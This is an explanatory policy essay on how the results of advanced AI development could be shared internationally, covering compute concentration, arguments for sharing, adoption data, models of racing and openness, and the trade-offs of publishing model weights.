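# Sharing the Results of Advanced AI: Collaborative Governance by States, Companies and the Public

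## What results of AI development can be shared, and who holds them now?

A small number of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Sharing the results of that work means giving people and countries something they would otherwise lack, which may be technical knowledge, use of the finished systems, part of the money those systems earn, or a say in how development proceeds. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much to share, with whom, and through what kind of institution. Much of the disagreement is about how a developer makes an AI system and who controls each step.

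The leading companies promised early on to share. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made "broadly distributed benefits" the first principle of its 2018 charter. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says its mission is to "ensure AI benefits everyone and helps solve the biggest challenges facing ...". Both are statements of purpose that set no amount or date. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) quotes both promises and uses the term benefit sharing for efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and social gains. The term covers only deliberate efforts, so a cheap AI tutor that reached a village school through ordinary competition would not count, even though the pupils would benefit.

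Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that "sharing" may be another name for dependence on the giver, and that talk of "benefits" leaves out what developers extracted from others to produce them. A country that depends on a foreign company's continued permission to use an AI system has received something, but less than a country that can run the system itself.

### Models, weights and compute

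An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, instead of rules written by a programmer. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers process an enormous amount of text, images or other data and gradually adjust the weights to improve the model's output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without further help from the company that made it. The computing power used to train and run models is called compute.

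A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability reached so far, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one in 2026. Transformative AI is AI able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Wiaterek and Snoeij take this definition from a paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research and give the example of market output soaring while wages collapse. The question of sharing matters mostly because AI could become transformative, though an institution founded today would start with today's frontier models.

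### From chips to profit

A company that wants to build a frontier model first needs chips. Nvidia and a few other firms design them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Chipmakers depend on the Dutch company ASML for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Data-centre operators then connect the chips in clusters of many thousands.

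*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the hardware for the cluster behind Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $3 billion. It puts one training run for the model's successor, Grok 4, at about $480 million in hardware and electricity, excluding salaries. The paper warns that the method behind these estimates has significant limitations, so their order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact figures.

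The company also needs data and people. Some of the largest known training sets hold more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Dennis and colleagues equate to about 128 million books. Top researchers can earn over $1 million a year.

The inputs to AI development are chips, data and skilled people, and they can be shared in several ways. A group of states can pay for a common pool of chips, a donor can subsidise time on a cloud company's machines, and a university can train engineers from abroad. But one input may do little good on its own. Chips are of limited use to a country without engineers to run them, and Dennis and colleagues note that about a third of the world's people still lack reliable internet access.

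The company then needs knowledge to train the model: the model's design, the code, the mix of data, and the procedures that make an expensive run succeed. Companies publish some of this and keep the rest secret. Published knowledge is more useful to readers who can afford to act on it, because full instructions for training a frontier model bring a laboratory little closer to having one if it has no cluster to train it on.

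Training gives the company a file of weights, and the company can then let others use the model in three ways. It can offer an application, such as a chat website. It can offer an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests to the model on the company's own computers. In both cases the company keeps the weights and can cut a user off. If it serves only users it has approved, the arrangement is called restricted access. The third way is to publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weights. Users must still pay for the compute to run it, but they can modify it and build on it, and the company cannot recall the copies.

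Finally, the company earns money from the model through subscriptions or a fee for each use, and it pays taxes on any profit. Companies could pledge part of that profit to people elsewhere, governments could pass on part of the tax, and a public fund could hold shares and distribute the dividends. Money is the most flexible result to share because recipients can spend it on AI or on other needs, such as clean water.

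Dennis and colleagues sort these options into three groups that roughly follow the value chain, the series of steps from raw inputs to profit. Developers or states can share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or financial proceeds. The scheme is a good one, but it counts knowledge of training methods as a resource, along with chips and data. There are two reasons to put knowledge in its own category. A laboratory that publishes a training method can still use it, unlike a country that gives away its chips, and the laboratory can never make its rivals forget the method.

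Decisions about AI also need a category. They include whether to train a larger model, which tests it must pass, which countries may use it and what they pay. Dennis and colleagues introduce "Sharing Governance" late in their discussion as a possible additional form of benefit sharing. It belongs with the other categories because the people who make these decisions also control how much knowledge, access and money everyone else receives. This makes five categories: knowledge, inputs, access, money and decisions.

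Multilateral and multi-stakeholder governance are the two broad ways to bring more people into the decisions. In multilateral governance, states decide together, as the members of the United Nations did in 2024 when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, which provides for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In multi-stakeholder governance, companies, researchers and civil groups take part in the decisions alongside states. For example, vaccine makers and civil-society groups sit with governments on the board of Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries. The choice between the two matters more for AI than for many technologies because private companies own the weights of the leading models and most of the chips. Governments that reached an agreement among themselves would still need those companies' cooperation.

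### Who holds what at the end of 2026

Compute is the easiest of these things to count, but estimates still depend on the method. Abecassis and colleagues gave the United States about 75% of global AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The shares come from the large chip clusters that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, could identify as of May 2025. In a chart Abecassis and colleagues drew from Epoch's October 2025 data, the clusters in the United States, China and the rest of the G7 add up to about 1.4 million "H100 equivalents" (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit), while Stanford HAI estimates the world's capacity at 17.1 million. The 75-15-5 split therefore covers roughly a tenth of the total. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster figures as a lower bound, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little.

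Epoch AI has since used customs records to track chips. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The 10% counts deliveries while the earlier 15% counts known clusters, so the difference does not show a Chinese decline. Within the customs data, however, the American share seems to be rising. 何映辰's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026) reports that it reached 78% of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026. The same article says that China has about 18% of AI chips by number, but that they are weaker on average.

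The figures above show where AI chips are located, but their ownership is more concentrated. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of all the compute in the country.

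Most frontier developers rent rather than own the chips on which they train and run their models, often from the five companies above, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The top laboratories probably use less than half of all AI compute, though Epoch AI expects their share to grow.

This division complicates matters for a government that wants to share or obtain compute. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) break the supply chain into 137 elements and record separately where a firm has its headquarters and where production takes place. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while activity in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of connection is enough to establish government control. A government may therefore have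 no power to share computing time at a data centre in its own capital.

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead AI development at the end of 2026. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek follow, and the best open-weights models are Chinese, some months behind the strongest closed ones. The gap in revenue is wider than the gap in capability. Epoch estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap in hardware is wider still. Epoch expects Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

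The middle powers, which rank behind the United States and China, have real AI talent and hardware but too little to sustain frontier development alone. Abecassis and colleagues, who call them bridge powers, point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than those two. This count is generous because it includes anyone who left Toronto or Paris for California many years ago, but talent is still less concentrated than chips.

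Knowledge and decisions are harder to measure. Abecassis and colleagues observe that leading laboratories protect their methods mainly as trade secrets and seldom through patents, which would require them to publish. On decisions, Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations review of seven recent international AI initiatives outside the UN, which found that only the G7 countries had joined all seven and 118 countries had joined none.

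### Six requirements

An institution that spread these results more widely would have to meet several demands, some of which conflict. Open weights can reach almost anyone, including people who mean harm. A council in which every affected country votes may take longer to decide than a company takes to train its next model. The six requirements below are a working list for judging proposals. They don't come from a treaty or a single author, although the first three and part of the fourth address difficulties that Dennis and colleagues raise.

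1. Benefits reach people who would otherwise lack them. A scheme that subsidises customers who would have bought the service anyway has moved money and shared nothing.

2. Dangerous capability does not spread. A model that helps a biologist design a vaccine may also help someone design a pathogen, so it matters which capabilities the institution passes on and whether it can withdraw them.

3. The leaders gain by joining. The companies and governments that hold most of the compute and the best models can stay out if they wish, and without them there is little to distribute.

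4. Those affected have a say, and no member can take over. This applies to the largest contributor as much as to a bloc of smaller members, and also to any company that runs the machines on the institution's behalf.

5. Members can check each other's promises. A laboratory that agrees to limit its training runs, or a state that agrees to hand over a share of its revenue, will want evidence that the others are doing the same.

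6. Decisions keep pace with the technology. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If members took two years to agree how to divide a quarter's supply, the quarterly supply would have grown about sixfold by the time they signed.

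## Why share widely, and would markets do it anyway?

Ordinary trade could bring AI to most of the world without any deliberate sharing, so supporters of wide sharing have to show what trade would leave out. They make four main arguments, which lead to different conclusions about what to share. In the table below, "control" can mean two things. A country controls its own systems if it has the weights, compute and skills to run them. It has some control over the frontier if it has a vote on what the leading developers do.

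| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | AI raises output. Poorer countries will gain late, or lose work, if nobody intervenes. | Share access and the means to use it, and share money where AI takes people's work. |
| Self-determination | Economies and public services will come to rely on AI. A country that cannot run or replace the systems it relies on is at their owner's mercy. | Share control of systems. |
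| A check on power | Whoever controls the most capable AI could dominate everyone else. Nobody should hold that much power unchecked. | Share control of the frontier. |
| Legitimacy | A few developers impose risks on everybody. People who bear a risk for someone else's gain have a claim on that gain. | Share money, and a say over the risk. |

### Growth in poorer countries

Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and at the current rate of improvement about 590 million still will in 2030. The world is also on course to meet only 17% of the targets in the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Dennis and colleagues cite these figures to argue for directing some of AI's gains to poorer countries. AI could help by raising output per worker, though economists disagree about how much. Daron Acemoglu expects a modest effect, while Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh think it is worth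 planning for far-reaching automation and much faster growth within a decade.

The argument also relies on the premise that poorer countries would miss out by default. There are two reasons to believe this. First, people without electricity, a device or an internet connection cannot use AI. Second, many poorer countries sell labour-intensive goods and services, such as clothing or call-centre work, because their workers cost less. If an AI system answers calls for even less, the customer no longer has a reason to hire abroad.

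The evidence on lost work comes mostly from rich countries. Dennis and colleagues cite American research on industrial robots: the industries and regions that adopted more of them became more productive, but workers' share of income shrank. Other research attributes more than half of the change in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2020 to automation's effect on wages. We can't infer much directly from either result about a call centre in Manila. The American government can tax robot owners and support the workers, but no government can do both when the owners live in California and the workers in the Philippines.

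The remedy depends on which of the two problems a country has. If people cannot use AI, they need access to it, including the power lines and teachers that make it usable. If they have lost work to AI, they need money, because access to AI does not replace their lost wages.

### Self-determination: dependency or weakness

A country can benefit from AI and still have no influence over the systems it uses. Such a country lacks what Dennis and colleagues call technological self-determination, a nation's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own values and interests. Abecassis and colleagues state the concern most strongly in their blueprint, arguing that a country unable to develop frontier models must choose between dependency and weakness.

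A health ministry that runs its hospitals on an American or Chinese model becomes dependent on the supplier, which could copy sensitive data, degrade the service or cut it off, and keep its best models for customers at home. The supplier's values would also shape every application the ministry built on the model, and the supplier's government could threaten to withdraw the model in a trade dispute. The ministry could avoid these risks by using little foreign AI, but if other ministries and firms did the same, the country would become weaker, falling behind in productivity, science and defence. Abecassis and colleagues expect the gap to widen if frontier states use AI to speed up their own AI research.

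In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela, and Anthropic did not offer its Claude models in those countries, Libya or Myanmar. These exclusions show that companies can withhold service from whole countries, but they are weaker evidence that a supplier would cut off a country that had come to rely on it.

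Open weights reduce dependence, since a ministry can run a downloaded model on its own machines, but Abecassis and colleagues argue that they don't end it. Licences restrict some uses (Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits most military ones), and open models lag behind closed ones. They put the lag at more than six months in one passage and at three months for certain capabilities in another. They also expect security agencies to press companies to stop releasing weights once the models become dangerous enough.

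The point about future releases is the most serious of these. A licence gives a company less control than a server does, because Meta could sue a foreign defence ministry but could not switch off its copy. A country that built its services on open weights would keep the model it had, but might never receive a successor. The choice is still less stark than "dependency or weakness" suggests, because for now a country can use an older system that nobody can withdraw instead of a newer one that its owner can.

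The dilemma is also different for a poor country. Abecassis and colleagues write for mid-sized economies, which could pool their chips and researchers to build a frontier model together. A country with few chips or researchers would probably be a customer of that partnership, so it would still depend on a foreign supplier, though it would have one more to choose from.

Self-determination is a reason to share control of AI systems, by sharing weights and compute and by training engineers. It gives little reason to share access alone, because the more hospitals use a foreign company's API, the more harm the company can do by closing it.

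### A check on concentrated power

Wiaterek and Snoeij list concentrated power among the dangers of transformative AI, and Abecassis and colleagues describe how it could arise. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs little. The company with the most customers can achieve the lowest training cost per customer and put its revenue into the next model. Such markets tend to end up with a few large winners, which in AI might also gain military and political power.

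Competition may weaken this effect. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. This suggests that no company can hold a market advantage for long with a fixed level of capability. But a company that always has the best model could hold power even if cheap imitations of each model soon appear. Ownership of compute is also becoming more concentrated, which makes it harder for newcomers to catch up.

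If advanced AI does risk concentrating power, sharing access does little to reduce that risk and may make it worse. A company that supplied the whole world for free would have more users, more data and more governments that needed its goodwill. Wiaterek and Snoeij warn that the United States could use benefit sharing to reinforce its dominance. Sharing money would reduce the wealth of the leading companies and states but still leave them making the decisions.

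That leaves control, either through votes on what the leaders do or through independent developers able to rival them. Independent developers are the stronger check, because a leader can ignore a vote more easily than it can ignore a competitor. But they also put dangerous capability into more hands, so this argument conflicts with the requirement to contain it.

### Legitimacy

AI can cause harm far from where companies develop it. Dennis and colleagues mention cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons, both of which can cross borders. A shopkeeper in Lagos bears some of this risk but has no vote in the countries that host the developers and owns no shares in the companies.

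The shopkeeper may be claiming a right to compensation, which money could satisfy, or a right to be asked first. A factory that pays its neighbours after polluting their river has compensated them, but it has not obtained their consent. Consent matters more as the possible harm grows, because nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe that kills them. For the worst risks, then, legitimacy is a stronger argument for giving people a say over development than for paying them.

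Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that people also have a claim to a share because they contributed. In global health, they note, poorer countries gave researchers access to genetic resources but rarely received much in return, such as products for use in a pandemic. People around the world likewise wrote much of the text that AI models learn from. That contribution supports giving a share of the money even to people who face no special risk.

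The legitimacy argument has two weaknesses. Everyone bears the risk, so a pensioner in Ohio has much the same claim as a farmer in Malawi, and legitimacy alone is no reason to favour the poor. The size of the claim also depends on how large the risk is, which experts dispute. But the argument does not depend on markets failing, because people who bear a risk without their consent have a complaint even if AI is cheap and available everywhere.

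### Would markets spread AI anyway?

A programme to share AI may be redundant if AI will soon be cheap everywhere, a possibility that Dennis and colleagues take seriously. Software spreads more easily than physical technology, and many developing countries are attractive markets because their populations and incomes are growing. The main chatbots were available in most countries by the start of 2025.

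Prices are the best evidence for this objection. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, identified the cheapest model at each date that could reach a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games. The price of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

Their worked example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. A reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 scored 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

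The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year when models first reach that score, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what people pay for AI in practice. One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money. If so, investors are subsidizing part of the fall, and it could reverse. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year, though even a 5-fold annual fall would cut the price of a $1 task to 4 cents in two years. The same study found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, so the newest capabilities remain expensive even as older ones quickly become cheap.

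Use has spread more slowly than prices have fallen. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It takes anonymous usage data from its own software and adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The table combines Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with second-quarter figures from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the next edition. Global North and Global South loosely refer to richer and poorer countries, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

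| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and in percentage points it is. In the first quarter of 2026, adoption rose by 2.8 points in the North and 1.3 in the South, so Microsoft says that it grew more than twice as fast in the North. Relative to its starting level, adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South, and the ratio between them has hardly changed in a year. These figures are consistent with a technology that is spreading everywhere at a similar rate from unequal starting points, and do not show poorer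 countries catching up.

Countries differ widely within each group. About 64% of working-age people in Singapore used AI in the second quarter, compared with 33% in the United States, which builds the leading models but ranks 21st in using them. In Thailand the share was 13.4%, up from 12.4% a quarter earlier, according to อินโฟเควสท์'s *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลก* (2026), a Thai news report. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, the first in the series, found that the gap with the North widens sharply in countries where output per person is below $20,000. In some of the least developed countries, fewer than 10% of working-age people used AI.

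Falling prices don't help people who cannot get online. By Microsoft's figures, 89% of people in the South have electricity, 66% use the internet and 48% have basic digital skills, compared with 98%, 90% and 70% in the North. Dividing the number of AI users by the number of people with digital skills gives 39% in the North and 32% in the South, a much smaller gap than the one in the table. Most of the gap in the table may therefore reflect differences in electricity, internet access and digital skills. But this calculation is rough, and Microsoft uses internet access to produce its estimates of AI use, which accounts for some of the link between the two.

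Language is another barrier, and markets remove it selectively. Microsoft credits AI's improved Japanese for part of the growth in Japan, where the share of people using AI rose by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. GPT-3.5 scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English on one standard test, while GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese on a harder one. Companies had good commercial reasons to improve their models for Japan's wealthy customers, and weaker ones to do the same for Malawi. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use less AI than their income and internet access would predict. Even so, the share of people using AI in Laos rose by 31% over the same period as in Japan.

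The data are weakest for the countries that matter most here. When Microsoft has too few observations for a country, it uses the regional average. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that this affects many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa, several of which have identical values. Our World in Data also warns, in *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), that the measure leaves out AI features inside other software. The measure also counts people who used AI, which is a poor guide to how much they gained.

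The redundancy objection is strong against subsidising chatbot access for people who are already online, because they will probably get today's capabilities cheaply within a year or two. It is much weaker against spending on electricity, connections, skills and neglected languages. It also has little bearing on lost wages. Competition passes some of AI's gains to customers through lower prices, but a person who has lost a job to AI may still be worse off.

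A year's delay in access hardly matters to a teacher who wants help with lesson plans, but it could matter a great deal to a country defending its banks against attackers with newer models. Markets do even less to spread control than to spread access. Singapore has a high rate of AI use, but that gives it no say in what the American companies build next.

### Can gifts create dependence?

A giver that can withdraw a gift has power over the recipient. Dennis and colleagues describe two risks. A frontier state might break its promise, which would leave a country that had planned its schools around free access worse off than if it had never received any. The gift might also come with conditions, such as a ban on developing rival models or a requirement to use the giver's cloud service. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, which moved green technology to poorer countries, is a precedent.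 Many of its projects came with intellectual-property terms that made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology to local needs.

The United States and China, the main givers, have strategic motives for sharing AI. Officials in the Trump administration have presented access to American AI as a way to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets. China's Global AI Governance Initiative makes "shared benefits" one of its three principles and promises help with infrastructure. Wiaterek and Snoeij compare this rivalry with foreign aid, but think AI could affect the world order more. Middle powers are important aid donors but supply much less AI, so a country that dislikes the American and Chinese terms has few other suppliers.

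This is a good objection to some gifts but a poor argument for relying on markets, because paying customers can lose access too, as the lists of excluded countries show. The danger comes from depending on a supplier that can cut off access, whether or not the recipient pays.

Dennis and colleagues reply that sharing schemes will need ways to hold givers to their commitments. They also suggest starting with digital infrastructure and with AI applications for development, which they consider promising and low-risk. Another advantage of infrastructure is that a donor cannot easily take back a power line or an engineer's training, whereas it can cancel cloud credits overnight. Open weights are just as hard to take back. But when capabilities are dangerous, the power to withdraw them is also a safeguard, so the form of sharing that best protects recipients from coercion may also be the worst at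 preventing misuse.

Wiaterek and Snoeij put more weight on bargaining power. They want poorer countries to find champions that can demand better terms, and they suggest India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote in 2025. India might ask for access to frontier systems and the means to develop them at home. That could work for India, but it would help other countries only if India bargained on their behalf, and its interests may differ from theirs. Malawi, which has no comparable market to offer, would need to negotiate as part of a larger group, and Wiaterek and Snoeij do not say who would organise one.

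## Which knowledge is safe to publish?

Published knowledge does not create the dependence that worries critics of AI gifts, because a developer cannot take a method back from the people who have read about it. One paper can also reach every laboratory in the world at little expense. But nobody can withdraw a paper that helps someone build a weapon or helps a reckless developer catch up with a careful one.

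The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* compares the kinds of knowledge that a developer could publish, including scientific ideas, source code, data, safety techniques, and the developer's capabilities, forecasts, goals and governance. A developer can be open about some of these and secretive about the rest.

### What publication does to a developer's lead

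Bostrom expects nearly every kind of openness to do good in the short term. Copying an algorithm costs almost nothing, so publishing it lets more people benefit from work already done. He makes an exception for code with a dangerous purpose, such as controlling autonomous weapons.

The medium-term effect is less clear, because publication also affects how much research companies do. A law that forced every developer to publish would reduce the profit from new ideas, and companies might spend less on finding them. A developer that publishes by choice has less effect on other companies' incentives. Bostrom thinks voluntary openness would probably speed up progress, while a law could speed it up or slow it down. Companies also have selfish reasons to publish, such as hiring better researchers, who want to build a reputation. In 2017 Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their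 latest work at conferences, but the leading laboratories now protect their methods mainly as trade secrets.

Whether publishing is safe in the long term depends on what happens shortly before someone builds AI far more capable than people. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to design and test, and the work can only start once the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can stop to do this work, but one with a month's lead would be overtaken if it stopped, perhaps by a rival that skips the work. A safety mechanism that makes the AI less effective causes the same problem. Bostrom imagines a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which only a developer far ahead of everyone else could use without losing its lead.

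Publishing science and code shortens the front-runner's lead and adds competitors. With more competitors, it is more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree to wait.

| Kind of knowledge | Short term | Long term | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | Good | Probably harmful close to the arrival of very advanced AI | Rivals catch up, so the leader loses the option of slowing down |
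| Data | Good | No separate verdict | Once methods are public, data and compute are the main remaining advantages |
| Safety techniques | Good | Good, if they reveal little else | More developers can use them, and outsiders can find mistakes |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Good | Mixed | Governments and the public can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals and governance | Good | Good | Rivals that expect to gain from the leader's success have less reason to rush |

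The entry on data implies that publishing a valuable dataset would also shorten the lead, at least over rivals with enough compute to use it.

Openness also has long-term advantages. It makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. It also lets outsiders correct a developer's blind spots, which Bostrom thinks are worse for safety than for capability. A developer soon notices if its AI cannot do a task, but gets much less feedback about whether the AI is safe. He still leans against openness about science and code in the final stages, though he calls his analysis tentative.

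The balance depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, and very advanced AI might save many of those people. Anyone who gives priority to people alive today therefore has a strong reason to want faster progress, and so more openness, while anyone who gives future generations equal weight will care more about avoiding a catastrophe that would prevent those generations from existing.

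A developer loses little by publishing ideas long before the final stages, because they would probably have spread by then anyway. It could therefore publish now and stop later. But openness also reassures rivals that they will share in the benefits, and a developer can't offer that reassurance if it plans to stop publishing when openness matters most.

Five American companies now own most of the world's AI compute, so one of Bostrom's assumptions no longer holds. He expected that if everyone had the same algorithms, influence would depend on computing power, which he described as fairly widely distributed. If a frontier laboratory published its methods today, those five companies and a few Chinese rivals could use them far more fully than a university in Nairobi could. Publication would therefore reduce the leading laboratory's advantage but do little to spread control.

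### Is it safer to know how close a rival is?

The argument that a narrow lead is dangerous also has a mathematical version. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), and the team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

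Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between them. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two laboratories have an enmity of 1 and both know that one is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chose complete safety, the laggard could win by choosing a safety level just below 0.9. The leader would then cut its own safety to stay in front, and the laggard would cut again. The cuts stop when the leader's safety level reaches 0.1. The laggard then can't overtake it even with no safety, so the leader builds the AI, with a 90% chance of disaster.

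The leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.8 could stop at a safety of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20%. If it published enough code to shrink its lead to 0.1, the risk would rise to 90%.

Code helps a rival catch up, but a developer can also reveal how capable it is without helping anyone. To see what difference that makes, Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. The teams may know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, which could happen if nobody knows how hard the AI is to build. Each may know only its own. Or everyone may know everything. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

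| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

With two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster rises as the teams learn more about their capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes less care the weaker it is. When μ is 2, it chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The stronger team still wins, so a high risk of disaster requires both teams to be weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams can also end up in a dangerous race if they are closely matched.

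When enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, the result reverses and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. A smaller μ means skill varies less between teams, so cutting corners can make more difference to who wins.

Moving from two teams to five makes all three situations more dangerous when μ is 2. This counts against creating more independent developers as a check on power, although extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters much more and each team knows only its own skill level.

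In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds decisiveness, a measure of how reliably a better score leads to victory. By its formula, a state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 77% at 6 and 98% at 20. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners gains a state little, so states take more care.

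When capabilities are revealed, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public information was more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness was above 6. Below that level, rivals that know they are close gain too little from cutting corners to justify the risk, but a state that only suspects it is behind may still cut them.

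Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had only four. Better information might have prevented the rush. Information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of Sputnik revealed a close race in space and prompted the American government to speed up a programme it had neglected.

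The missile case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States kept building after it learned the truth and had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965. Disclosure may come too late to calm a race once countries have built factories and committed money.

The atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results. As the prospect of a bomb became clearer, American scientists began to conceal their work. This supports Bostrom's view that openness is safer early on than in the final stages.

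It is harder to say which stage AI has reached. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about imminent human-level AI, citing experts who thought it was decades away. An AI model has since found new attacks on cryptographic systems, which makes that timescale less reliable. If decisiveness is rising, a developer that announces its progress may push a close rival to cut corners on safety. Governments still need the information to prepare, but they could receive test results privately.

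### Open weights

Bostrom's list does not include model weights, but the main dispute about openness is now over them. Weights are more useful to most people than a paper or source code, because users don't have to pay to train the model themselves.

Open weights have three main advantages. Outside researchers can examine how the model works internally and test it in ways its developer did not think of. Users can adapt it, so a university in Malawi could train it further on Chichewa text. Users also keep their copy whatever the developer does later.

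Open weights provide less independence than the number of separate users suggests, because a thousand organisations may run copies of the same model, and all the copies may have the same flaw. Bostrom similarly argues that AI systems are less likely to keep one another in check if they share a design.

The main disadvantage of publishing a model's weights is that the developer cannot recall or repair the copies. If a company finds that its chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, it can fix the version on its own servers for every user at once, but not the versions people have downloaded. People with the weights can also train the model further, which may remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

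The time gained by keeping model weights closed depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Estimates of this lag by Abecassis and colleagues and by Epoch AI range from three months to a year. If the lag persists, anyone could be able to download a model with a dangerous capability within about a year of that capability first appearing in a closed model. That leaves time to repair software or improve the screening of DNA orders, but only if someone acts on the warning. The estimates rely on general measures of capability, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

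Records of misuse are a poor guide to the relative danger of open and closed models. A company can monitor requests to its own servers and report the criminals it catches, but nobody monitors a copy of an open model on a private computer. A lack of reported cases involving open models may only mean that nobody could see them.

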